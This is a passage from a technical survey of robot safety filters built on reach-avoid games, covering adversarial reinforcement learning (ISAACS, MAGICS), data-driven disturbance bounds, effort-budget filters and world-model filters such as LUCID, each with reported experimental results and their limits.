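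Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, in three tasks involving balance, rough ground and flying balls. The one-step discounted method labelled 49 to 60 per cent of the unsafe states safe, while the new method, with a lookahead of up to 200 steps, mislabelled 0.2 to 6.5 per cent of them. A one-step variant of the new method did about as badly as the discounted one, which suggests that the short lookahead caused most of the errors. On data from a real humanoid, the error rate fell from 45 to 20 per cent when people pushed the robot and from 72 to 31 per cent when they threw balls at it. These experiments estimate V for a fixed robot policy and have no trained adversary, so they don't show how to find the best policy or the worst disturbance.

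### How ISAACS trains a robot and its adversary

*ISAACS* combines the discounted equation with adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a robot policy and an adversary policy train against each other in simulation. Its critic, Q(x, u, d), estimates the discounted value of the game if the robot applies u and the adversary applies d in state x. The two policies can share one critic because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

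Hsu and colleagues first train the robot without disturbances, and then train an adversary against that fixed robot. After this preparation, both players learn in repeated rounds:

1. The program draws a starting state, and picks an adversary from a leaderboard of policies saved earlier in training.
2. The robot plays against this adversary for up to 200 steps of 0.1 seconds. The program stores the state, both actions, the next state x′ and its margin g′ for every step.
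3. The program draws a batch of stored steps and moves the critic's estimate for each one towards the target (1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }, where u′ and d′ are the actions that the current actors would choose in x′.
4. It changes the adversary's actor to lower Q and, less often, changes the robot's actor to raise Q.
5. From time to time it adds the current policies to the leaderboard, plays every robot policy against every adversary policy, and ranks them by how often they win. If a list is full, the program drops the worst policy.

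In the Isaacs equation, the adversary replies to the robot's choice. Training imitates this by updating the adversary more often than the robot, so that the adversary can adapt while the robot barely changes. The leaderboard keeps the robot from specialising against a single opponent. Adversaries that win more often are chosen more often in later rounds, so a robot that loses its ability to resist an old attack will soon face it again. Both actors also get a bonus for acting randomly, which shrinks as training proceeds, so that they try many actions early on.

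### How close the learned solution came to the grid

Hsu and colleagues compared the networks with their grid solution for the race car by evaluating the critic and the policies from every grid cell. The networks take up 284 KB, less than 1/2,000 of the grid's size.

The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent, so it was too cautious far more often than too optimistic. Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution, the learned robot policy failed from 10.4 per cent of the states in which the grid's own robot policy stays safe. The learned adversary was also imperfect. The learned robot policy survived against it in 12 per cent of the states where that policy fails against the worst-case disturbance.

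Even a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent matters, because a safety filter acts near the boundary of the safe set, where such errors are most likely. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the learned fallback policy could keep the car safe but the task policy would break a constraint. A filter that used only the sign of the critic kept the car safe in 94 per cent of runs against the worst-case disturbance. Raising the filter's threshold from zero to 0.05 eliminated the failures. But an engineer has to find such a threshold by trial, which is hard to do before a real robot is in use, so *ISAACS* adds a separate check at run time.

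### Why the two players can go round in circles

Each player trains against an opponent that is also changing. A legged robot may learn to brace against pushes from the left, so the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then adapts and loses its defence on the left, so the adversary can go back to pushing from that side. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *MAGICS* that such oscillations can keep training from converging.

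A small example shows the mechanism. Describe the robot's policy by one number θ and the adversary's by one number ψ, and let the payoff be:

J = ½θ² + 2θψ + ½ψ²

The robot chooses θ to raise J, and the adversary chooses ψ to lower it. The adversary's best reply to any θ is ψ = −2θ, which gives J = −1.5θ². The robot should therefore choose θ = 0. But as long as the adversary stays at ψ = 0, J equals ½θ², so the robot can raise J by moving θ away from zero in either direction.

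If both players follow their own gradients with a learning rate of 0.1, they circle the solution and end each lap of about 37 steps some 70 per cent farther from it. If the adversary's learning rate is 0.4 instead, each lap takes about 18 steps and brings them more than 80 per cent closer, because the adversary responds before the robot has moved far.

### MAGICS: the critic moves first

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a choice and the followers respond. *MAGICS* treats training as such a game with three players. The critic leads, the robot's actor follows, and the adversary's actor moves last. The adversary has a higher learning rate than the robot, as in the example above.

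The new element is the critic's update. An ordinary critic reduces its error as if the actors would stay the same, but the actors use the critic's estimates to decide how to change, so every change to the critic also changes the play it has to predict. *MAGICS* includes this side effect. With L for the critic's error and ω for its parameters, the gradient is:

total gradient of L = ∇L − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂

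The first term, ∇L, is the ordinary gradient with respect to ω. In the correction, h₁ describes how a change in ω alters the directions of the actors' updates, H contains the second derivatives of the payoff with respect to the actors' parameters, and h₂ describes how those parameters affect the critic's error. Together they predict where the actors would settle after a small change to the critic, and how that would change L.

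Wang and colleagues apply the idea to two standard algorithms. With A2C, which learns only from fresh runs, one step takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary step. With SAC, the algorithm behind *ISAACS*, the full correction takes about 10.5 times as much, and approximating H reduces this to 1.8 times.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem concerns points where no player can gain by a small change, given the order of moves. If training starts close enough to such a point and the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the robot, the three networks converge to it with probability one. The theorem also requires smooth gradients, unbiased sampling noise, and a critic whose learning rate shrinks to zero relative to the actors' rates. A companion result shows that other points where all the gradients are zero are unstable when the adversary learns fast enough,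 so a small disturbance lets training escape.

The result holds only near the point where training settles. It doesn't specify how near, or guarantee that networks with random initial parameters will get that close. At that point, no slightly different adversary does better, but a very different attack might still defeat the robot. Wang and colleagues also note that an equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from one in which the players choose optimally at every state, as in the Isaacs equation. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the learned V has the right sign.

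*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) also lets some parts of the system learn faster than others. It trains one policy for both task and safety against an adversarial disturbance. In its equation, the safety value of the robot's current policy limits the reward the robot can count on. The updates for the safety value and the joint value are each a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but there is no such proof for the pair, because a tiny change in value can make the policy switch actions. By letting the safety value learn faster than the joint value, Rao and colleagues prove convergence for finite tables of states and actions. In their experiments with neural networks, the trained policies committed almost no safety violations.

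### How MAGICS did in tests

In one test, the robot had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while an adversary applied its own torque. Wang and colleagues compared *MAGICS* with a baseline in which all the networks learn at the same rate, and with an ablation, which has the faster adversary but the ordinary critic. They then played each robot policy against each adversary in five sets of 100 games. With A2C, the robot's win rates were:

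| Robot policy | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the ablation's adversary | Against the baseline's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Ablation | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The *MAGICS* robot did best against all three adversaries. The ablation did worse than the baseline, so the faster adversary did not help here without the new critic. The baseline robot won more often against the *MAGICS* adversary than against its own, so the table offers little support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that *MAGICS* also produces a stronger adversary. With SAC, the *MAGICS* robot's advantage was smaller. It won 66.5 per cent of games against the *MAGICS* adversary, compared with 61.25 per cent for the baseline robot, and against the baseline's adversary the ablation won more often than either.

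The differences were larger for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Against the *MAGICS* adversary, the *MAGICS* policy averaged 972 points with A2C, while the baseline averaged 361. With SAC, the averages were 1,444 and 990. When the adversary tipped the robot over, the A2C version of *MAGICS* could roll it back onto its feet, whereas the baseline left it wriggling along on its face and back.

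Wang and colleagues then combined *MAGICS* with the discounted safety equation to train a policy for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. Training ran for 1.5 million steps, with simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. In the physical test, a person pulled on the robot from various angles. The *MAGICS* policy kept it standing for the full 25 seconds under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, while with a policy trained using *ISAACS*, the robot fell at a lower peak force. This test is better read as a demonstration than a measurement, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials and a person pulling by hand does not apply the same forces twice.

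### Training for reward instead of safety

The Half Cheetah test is an example of ordinary *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Wang and colleagues trace to Pinto and colleagues in 2017. The robot tries to collect as much total reward as possible over time, and the adversary tries to reduce that total. The designer has to express safety as a penalty within the total.

In their 2021 paper, Hsu and colleagues tested reward-based training without an adversary by steering a moving point past obstacles to a target. When the penalty for a collision equalled the reward for arriving, the point usually succeeded but often passed close to the obstacles. With a tenth of that penalty, training was much slower than with the reach-avoid equation. They then placed two thin obstacles in the point's way. Even when a collision ended the training run, the reward-based policies failed to get around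 the obstacles from the central region below them, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded almost everywhere. A reward-based method can therefore produce a capable robot, but its value function does not identify a safe set.

### When the adversary misses the worst attack

When a robot is trained against an adversary, bad play by either actor makes V wrong, and better convergence does not remove this weakness. If the robot's actor plays badly, its games go worse than they need to, so V comes out too low and the resulting filter is too cautious. A bad adversary lets the robot survive in states where a better opponent would defeat it, so V comes out too high, which is unsafe. The discount also pushes V too high.

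The 2021 paper by Hsu and colleagues includes a direct test of this, in which an attacking car must reach a target before an identical defending car catches it. The attacker corresponds to the robot in the reach-avoid game and the defender to its adversary. Over about 11 million starting states, the network had a false-success rate of 23.3 per cent. A false success is a state from which the network predicted that the attacker would win, but the attacker lost when the cars followed the learned policies.

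Hsu and colleagues then replaced the learned defender with a search through 59,049 sequences of turns. The search found a winning defence in 33 per cent of the sampled states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender. In some cases, the defender won by blocking the way to the target instead of chasing the attacker. In one case, it made an odd-looking turn that led to positions that were rare in training, where the network's estimates were poor.

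The pendulum results show the same problem on a smaller scale. The *MAGICS* robot won 78.8 per cent of games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 67.4 per cent against the ablation's adversary. An engineer who tests a robot only against the adversary it trained with will overestimate its safety. The relevant measure is the robot's *exploitability*, which is how far its payoff can fall below the value of the game when it faces the strongest opponent against it. Training a new adversary against the finished robot gives a better estimate, but only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger adversary may exist.

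### DeepReach: training on the equation itself

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, needs no trained adversary. According to Hsu and colleagues, methods of this kind pick random states and times, measure how much the network violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjust the network to reduce the violation. The network must equal g at the end of the horizon, and this information gradually spreads to earlier times.

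Suppose a network has learned V = p − s²/8 for the robot approaching the wall. This formula is correct only on a level floor. At 6 m/s on the worst slope, full braking changes this V at a rate of −6 + (6/4) × (4 − 1) = −1.5. The equation requires a rate of zero, so training would correct the network at that point. With the right formula, V = p − s²/6, the rate is zero.

The program finds the worst slope by algebra, so it doesn't rely on an adversary that could miss it. However, the engineer must supply the equations of motion, usually in a form where the controls enter linearly, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a simulator.

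DeepReach checks the equation only at sampled points, and a network with a small average violation can still have the wrong sign at some states, marking unsafe states as safe or safe states as unsafe. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to networks that learn barrier functions, another kind of safety function. They argue that meeting the conditions at sampled states does not guarantee meeting them at the states in between, so the trained network needs separate verification.

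## How strong should the adversary be when the robot has learned its model from data?

The methods in the last section solve the game for an adversary whose limits the engineer has already chosen, so their results depend on those limits. Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 6 m/s on a floor whose slope can remove up to 1 m/s² of braking. If the engineer assumes at most 0.5 m/s², the safety guarantee is false. Assuming 3 m/s² to be careful means the robot must start braking 18 m from the wall and can hardly move indoors. But a robot that learns its own model also collects a record of the model's mistakes, and engineers can use that record to set the limits.

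### Fitting the bound to measured errors

In their 2017 framework, Fisac and colleagues treat everything the motion model leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x) that depends on the state. While the robot runs, it measures its actual acceleration and subtracts the model's prediction. The remainder is a noisy sample of d at that state. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that turns such samples into an estimate for every other state. For each x it gives a bell curve with mean m(x) and standard deviation σ(x), narrow near the states the robot has visited and wide far from them. The adversary may then choose any disturbance in this interval:

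m(x) − zσ(x) ≤ d ≤ m(x) + zσ(x)

The number z sets the probability p that the interval contains the true disturbance. For p = 95 per cent and a single disturbance, z is 1.96. If the disturbance has several components, each gets its own slightly wider interval, so that all the intervals contain their true values at once with probability p. A program then solves the game on a grid with these intervals in place of one fixed bound, which makes the adversary stronger where the robot has less good data.

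Suppose the robot estimates from measurements near the wall that the slope removes 0.5 m/s² of braking, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The interval reaches up to 0.89 m/s², so the robot needs 5.8 m to stop from 6 m/s and is unsafe at 5.5 m from the wall. After more runs over the same floor, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the top of the interval to 0.60 m/s². The robot now needs only 5.3 m to stop, so the same state is safe.

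The engineer still has to pick p. A value close to 1 makes the adversary strong everywhere and may leave a tiny safe set or none. A low value gives a large safe set that later measurements are more likely to contradict.

### Checking the bound while the robot moves

Solving the game again takes seconds or minutes, and a robot can get into trouble faster than that. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a check that runs between solutions. Each new measurement updates the Gaussian process, and the robot computes λ(x), the probability that the disturbance at its current state still lies in the interval used for the game. This probability starts at p. In the example above, suppose new measurements move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.58 m/s² and leave the standard deviation at 0.05. Then λ drops from 95 to 64 per cent, because the estimate is now close to the edge of the old interval. The filter has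 a second condition with a threshold λ₀:

apply the task policy if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, and the fallback policy otherwise

The fallback can therefore take over well inside the safe set, when the model has become doubtful.

The guarantee behind this rule covers only one state at one instant. If the disturbance at a state with V ≥ 0 lies in its interval with probability q, then the fallback control keeps V from falling at that state with probability at least q. This does not give the probability that the robot stays safe for the whole run, and Fisac and colleagues call the rule a heuristic for that purpose.

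They also derive a guarantee for the whole run from their result that a robot stays safe if the disturbance bound is correct along a single level of V. Let γ(x) be the probability that, for at least one level α between 0 and V(x), the disturbance lies in its interval at every state where V = α. If the fallback takes over whenever γ falls to a threshold γ₀, the robot stays safe for all time with probability at least γ₀. Both guarantees assume that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly, including how quickly it varies across states.

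Computing γ is hard because the intervals must hold at many states at once. If the errors at 25 states were independent, 95 per cent intervals would all hold only 28 per cent of the time. A Gaussian process treats errors at nearby states as related, so the actual probability is higher, but finding it requires a joint calculation over all the states. The numerical methods of the time could handle about 25 points. Fisac and colleagues used the local check in their experiments, which takes less computation.

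### Three flights close to the ground

In the first experiment, a quadrotor started in mid-air with a learning controller whose parameters were all zero, so it fell. The game used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². Near the floor, the fallback applied full thrust and stopped the fall. The fallback repeatedly took over for about 40 seconds, which slowed learning because the controller could learn little about its own commands while the fallback was flying. After 60 seconds, the quadrotor was roughly following a path that dipped to 0.1 m above the floor, and it had never crashed.

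The second experiment switched on the Gaussian process. After 10 seconds of data, the program computed a new bound and a new safe set in about 2 seconds. The bound was too narrow and the safe set too large. The quadrotor later measured disturbances close to the edge of the interval, and the online check repeatedly stopped it from descending. The small sample had produced a false guarantee, and only the check kept the vehicle safe. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, lay between the other two, and the check did not activate again.

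In the third experiment, the one with the fan described earlier, only the vehicle with the online check stayed off the floor. The bound of ±2 m/s² easily covered the model's ordinary errors, but no one could have predicted a fan from the data. These flights involved only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that grids and Gaussian processes both scale poorly to more.

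### Limiting the adversary's total effort

An interval limits the disturbance at each moment, so the adversary may push at the limit forever. Real gusts and shoves are often strong but brief. To cover them, the engineer has to raise the limit, and the adversary can then apply the force of a gust without pause. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total effort instead. They fix a fallback policy and define J(x) as the least effort that any disturbance needs to cause a failure from state x:

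J(x) = min over disturbances that cause a failure, of ∫ ℓ(d(t)) dt

The function ℓ is the penalty per second for a disturbance, for example the disturbance's absolute size. J is zero in the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause a failure.

Suppose the robot is on a level floor and its fallback accelerates it away from the wall at 4 m/s². Let ℓ be the absolute size of the disturbance. The attack that takes the least effort is one sudden shove at the start, which gives J = √(8p) − s, where p is the gap and s is the speed towards the wall. When the robot is 5.5 m away and moving at 6 m/s, J = 0.63 m/s, so a shove that adds 0.63 m/s makes it crash. A slope that removes 1 m/s² of braking also causes a crash, but it acts for 1.4 seconds before impact, so it takes more than twice the effort.

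J can rank states differently from V because V measures clearance, while J measures how hard it is to cause a failure. The robot at 5.5 m would stop with a metre to spare, so its V is 1.0 m. A robot 0.5 m from the wall but backing away at 2 m/s has a lower V, 0.5 m, yet it would take a shove of 4 m/s to drive it into the wall.

The filter lets the task policy act while J is above a budget D and switches to the fallback when J falls to D or below. If the robot starts with J at least D, no disturbance with a total effort below D can make it fail. If the robot did fail, there would be a last moment when J equaled D. The fallback would be in control from then on, so by the definition of J the disturbance must have used at least D of effort after that moment. The same argument shows that once J has risen above D again, causing a failure takes at least D of further effort, regardless of how much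 the disturbance used earlier.

Because the adversary's effort adds up over time, a standard reinforcement learning program can estimate J. So and colleagues train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible, then train the fallback to stay in states where causing a failure takes a lot of effort, and finally train the adversary again.

In one simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of five faster agents that could briefly lunge at it. Filters trained against a momentary bound, as in *ISAACS*, gave too little protection when the bound was small and held the robot back when the bound was large. LEAP, which sets no limit on momentary force, gave a better trade-off between safety and progress than any of the bounds tested. It also did best when a four-legged robot had to walk between waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it at random, and the momentary-bound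 filter came second. An effort budget suits brief disturbances like these lunges. When the disturbance was a lag in the robots' own motors, the momentary-bound filter was competitive up to a moderate delay and fell behind only at long delays.

The engineer still has to choose D, and the method has no way to set it from data. The guarantee also requires the exact J, but So and colleagues estimate it with neural networks and several heuristic corrections. If the adversary misses the attack that gives the lowest value, the estimate of J is too high.

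### Safety filters inside a world model

So far, the disturbance has had a physical meaning, such as a slight loss of braking or a push. For some tasks, nobody can write down the state, let alone the disturbance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that must lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. If the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag too quickly, the sweets will spill whatever it does next. So the arm can be in an unsafe state before any sweets spill, like a car that has braked too late but not yet crashed.

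Their *latent safety filter* replaces the equations of motion with a world model trained on recorded camera images and actions. One network, the encoder, compresses what the robot has seen into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z. Another predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state after a given control. A classifier trained on images of safe and failed outcomes supplies the margin g(z). Reinforcement learning then solves the safety game entirely on predicted states, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more to learn. The equation, without its discount, is:

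V(z) = min{ g(z), max over u, of E[V(z′)] }

Here E is the average over the predicted next states z′. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained by imitation. They caution that even an exact solution would give assurance only with respect to the training data. Li uses the same design on a walking humanoid, with laser scans as well as camera images.

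This equation has no adversary, and the average makes it too optimistic. Suppose a control leads to a state with V = +1 four times in five and to a state with V = −1 otherwise. The average is +0.6, so the filter allows the control, even though one time in five it leads to a failure that the robot cannot prevent.

Nakamura and colleagues mention two possible remedies. The robot could draw several predictions and use the worst, or it could use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Both usually rely on samples, which can miss rare outcomes. For example, ten samples have only about a 40 per cent chance of including an outcome with a probability of 5 per cent.

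### When the model imagines things

A world model can also predict impossible outcomes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a small car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove in, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

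Seo and colleagues deal with this by training several networks to make the same prediction. Where the training data are thin, the networks' predictions tend to differ. If they differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid situations that the training data cover poorly. The researchers use conformal prediction on held-out runs to set the threshold so that the filter accepts most familiar situations.

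Their method guards against errors that favour the robot. It does not cover familiar situations in which the same control can end well or badly. The robot needs an adversary for those situations, but an adversary that searches for the model's worst prediction will also find predictions of things that cannot happen.

### LUCID: an adversary that distorts predictions

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) present LUCID, a method that lets the adversary change the world model's predictions within limits. Their main example is a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras cannot show. The world model has no variable for the oil, but the oil's effect appears as spread in the predicted next state.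 The adversary can therefore reproduce that effect by shifting the prediction towards the bad outcomes within the spread.

Let f be the predicted distribution of the next latent state, and f̃ the distribution that the adversary puts in its place. The uncertainty set F(z, u) contains every f̃ that meets two conditions:

KL(f̃ ‖ f) ≤ ε₁, and P(score(z′) > ε₂) ≤ α

The first condition uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²). A limit of 2 therefore lets the adversary move the mean by up to two standard deviations. The adversary can change little where the model predicts the outcome precisely, but much more where the outcome depends on hidden oil and σ is large. A limit on the ordinary distance between the means would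 allow the same shift everywhere.

In the second condition, another network scores how unlike the training data each latent state looks. The adversary may put only a small probability α on states that score above ε₂.

Conformal prediction sets both limits. For ε₁, Seo and Bajcsy measure the divergence between the state the encoder inferred from the real images and the model's prediction at every step of each held-out run. They then rank the runs by their largest divergence. In the toy-car test described below, they had 1,000 runs and a target of 99 per cent, so the limit is the 991st smallest value. A new run from the same source stays within the limit at every step with probability at least 99 per cent. The egg task had only 50 calibration runs, too few for a level above 98 per cent.

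Using the same procedure for ε₂ gives a weaker assurance. It limits how often the method rejects a real state by mistake, but it does not guarantee that the method will reject impossible states, because nobody has a sample of those to calibrate on.

The Isaacs equation becomes:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max over u, min over f̃ in F(z, u), of E[V(z′)] }, with z′ drawn from f̃

The adversary picks a distribution rather than a single outcome, so the equation still contains an average, but over a distorted prediction. Seo and Bajcsy solve it with adversarial training like that described in the last section. One network produces the distortion, and the training penalizes distortions that exceed the limits. Seo and Bajcsy also keep the earlier rule that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, to stop the robot's policy from exploiting the model.

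V provably never overestimates safety if the real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set and the solution is exact. In practice, conformal prediction makes it likely but not certain that the set contains the real dynamics, and training only approximates the solution.

### How LUCID compares with sampling

Seo and Bajcsy first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the right answer on a grid. The car drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.25 m, but the filter sees only images. In one setting, the sign of the steering command flips at random, so the best defence is to drive straight. In the other, the car drifts at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. All the filters used the same world model. To find how often each filter misjudged a state, Seo and Bajcsy compared its verdicts with the grid solution at 50 values of each of the three state variables. To find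 the failure rates, they ran each filter on 1,000 random sequences of actions, half of which lead to failure under the worst disturbance:

| Filter | Steering flips: unsafe states called safe | Steering flips: safe states called unsafe | Steering flips: failure rate | Drift: unsafe states called safe | Drift: safe states called unsafe | Drift: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
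| Worst of 10 samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the lowest failure rate in both settings, but its map of the safe set was not always better. A filter that took the worst of ten samples was just as accurate overall with steering flips, and it missed fewer unsafe states in both settings. LUCID's lower failure rate with steering flips must come from its fallback policy, which trained against a deliberate adversary instead of whatever the samples contained. Ten samples are also more likely to cover two possible outcomes than a continuous range of drifts. With drift, the sampling filter wrongly rejected seven times as many safe states as LUCID.

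### What happens when the limits are wrong

The toy car also shows how much the result depends on the uncertainty set. Seo and Bajcsy retrained the filter with one part of the set changed at a time:

| Uncertainty set | Steering flips: unsafe called safe | Steering flips: safe called unsafe | Drift: unsafe called safe | Drift: safe called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
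| Half the KL limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Twice the KL limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| No plausibility condition | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary distance instead of KL | 0.0% | 79.0% | 25.0% | 0.1% |

In the drift setting, halving the KL limit made the filter miss over a quarter of the unsafe states, and doubling it made the filter reject nearly three quarters of the safe ones. An engineer who guessed the limit would be unlikely to get within a factor of two of the right value.

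Without the plausibility condition, the adversary exploits hallucinated states, which are latent states that are close to the prediction in KL divergence but correspond to nothing that could happen. The world model has no useful training on these states, so the adversary can pick one from which the model predicts a crash. It can do this from almost anywhere, so V becomes negative even in safe states. Seo and Bajcsy confirmed the mechanism by reversing the adversary's aim, so that it tried to help the robot. Without the plausibility condition, the model then predicted escapes from states in which a crash was already unavoidable.

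The same effect appeared in a simulated task where a robot arm tilts one block so that a second slides onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounce varied from run to run. Without the plausibility condition, the adversary chose physically impossible ways for the block to fall, and the filter blocked the arm so often that it never completed the task. With LUCID, the failure rate of one task policy fell from 54 to 19 per cent and its success rate rose from 44 to 73 per cent. The filter based on average predictions left both rates almost unchanged.

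A second test on the blocks shows that this caution can prevent failures without helping the robot finish its task. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounce. With LUCID, 77 of the demonstrations led to no failures under any combination, compared with 10 without a filter. But the overall success rate rose only from 33 to 34 per cent, because in most of the runs where the filter prevented a failure, the arm did not finish.

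### The fried egg

Seo and Bajcsy recorded 900 runs of the real arm, a Franka Research 3, under human control and labelled the failures frame by frame. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. To test each filter, they replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on each of the three surfaces, 150 runs in all. They report a failure rate of 13 per cent with LUCID and 44 per cent with a filter trained on average predictions, which worked only on some of the surfaces.

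They also used the adversary without a filter, to choose between plans. A large pretrained robot policy proposed eight short sequences of actions, the world model predicted the outcome of each under the adversary's distortion, and the arm carried out the one with the best prediction. The success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Choosing by ordinary predictions did no better than the policy alone, because the model predicted good outcomes for risky motions too. With 20 trials per method, the gain is seven more eggs served, and a gap that large would turn up about once in 18 comparisons even if the two methods were equally good.

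LUCID can make the robot guard only against outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. For example, if no egg in the training data stuck to the spatula, the adversary cannot produce that outcome.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

LUCID is calibrated before the robot starts work, so its calibration can become wrong when conditions change, just as a disturbance bound can if it was fitted before someone turned on a fan. Cao and Bansal (2026) present an online check for world models in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Inside the zone, a group of networks trained on the same data made similar predictions, all of them wrong. A filter that relies on disagreement between the networks failed to detect the error, and the car hit an obstacle.

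At each step in Cao and Bansal's method, the robot compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new image. The recent errors set a radius through *adaptive conformal inference*, which widens the radius after an error exceeds it and otherwise slowly shrinks it. The filter then uses the lowest V within that radius of the next prediction. They cap the radius, based on earlier runs, so that the filter doesn't consider latent states that make no physical sense. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

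Their theorem shows that, with high probability, the fraction of steps where the error exceeds the radius is at most the chosen target plus a small allowance for the cap and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a target of 10 per cent, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a run of 200 steps, the last term is still 9.5 percentage points. Because of the cap, the theorem also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs. If those took place on dry ground, a slippery patch breaks that assumption, although the filter may still react to the patch, as it did in the simulation. The theorem does not limit when the error exceeds the radius, so all of those steps could come just before a collision.

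## What changes when the robot's belief about its opponent is part of the game?

The uncertainty sets in the last section cover errors in a robot's model of physics. The car at the crossing is also uncertain about what kind of opponent it faces, and it will have more information a second from now. Hu pointed out in 2025 that most safety filters use only the physical state and are designed as if the robot learns nothing while the filter is in control. *Deception Game*, by Hu and colleagues, drops that assumption and makes the robot's belief part of the state of the game.

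### The trouble with holding information fixed

An engineer can use a belief without making it part of the game. The robot uses its current belief to pick a set of possible opponent actions, then solves the ordinary safety problem for that set or looks up the solution. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies this method to a robot near a walking person. The robot tracks how well its model fits the person's path. When the person leaves the direct route to get around an obstacle, the robot's confidence in the model drops, the set of predicted positions grows, and the robot swerves to stay clear.

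Hu and colleagues count this among the methods that make static assumptions, because each calculation treats the robot's present information as final. This can make the robot either unsafe or too cautious. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that it faces a pedestrian rather than a Segway. If it solves the game for a pedestrian only, it may discover that it faces a Segway only when it can no longer escape. If it solves the game for both types, it must plan for an 8 m/s Segway three seconds from now, although by then it would probably have observed enough to know which type it faces.

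### Adding the belief to the state

The new state joins the physical state x and the belief b:

z = (x, b)

In the crossing scene, z has eight numbers, seven for the car and the person and one for the probability of "pedestrian", which also fixes that of "Segway". The belief changes through the *learning dynamics* f_L, which can be any rule that turns the old belief and a new observation into a new belief. With Bayesian updating, the probability of type θ after the opponent takes action d is:

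new b(θ) ∝ P(d | x, θ) · b(θ)

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to total one. The next joint state, F(z, u, d), consists of the next physical state, f(x, u, d), and the updated belief.

Every action by the opponent now both moves the person and changes what the car believes about the person. The car's control does not enter the belief update directly, so it can affect the belief only by creating a situation the opponent has to respond to.

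### Which actions the robot still guards against

Each type has a known set of possible actions, U_θ. Call the direction in which a Segway can travel "down" and the opposite direction "up", so that the limits given earlier run from 2 m/s down to 2 m/s up for a pedestrian and from 8 m/s down to zero for a rider. The *inferred control bound* combines the action sets of all the types that the robot still considers likely enough:

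Û(z) = the union of U_θ over every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The designer chooses the threshold ε and can set a different one for each type. At ε = 0.2 and even odds, both types are above the threshold, so the car guards against any velocity between 8 m/s downward and 2 m/s upward. If the probability of "pedestrian" falls below 0.2, the car stops guarding against upward movement, and if that of "Segway" does, it stops guarding against downward speeds above 2 m/s.

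The bound does not tie the opponent to one type. While both types pass, the opponent in the game may move down at 8 m/s in one step and up at 2 m/s in the next, which neither a pedestrian nor a rider could do. This makes the game more cautious than it needs to be.

The *inference hypothesis* is the assumption that the opponent's next action always lies in Û(z). This means that before the opponent acts, the robot has already given a probability of at least ε to some type that could take that action. Hu and colleagues stress that this is a claim about inference and not about causes, since the robot's belief does not restrict what the opponent does. In their example, a car starts out convinced that people do not cross highways. By the time someone begins to cross, the car should have seen enough to take the possibility seriously.

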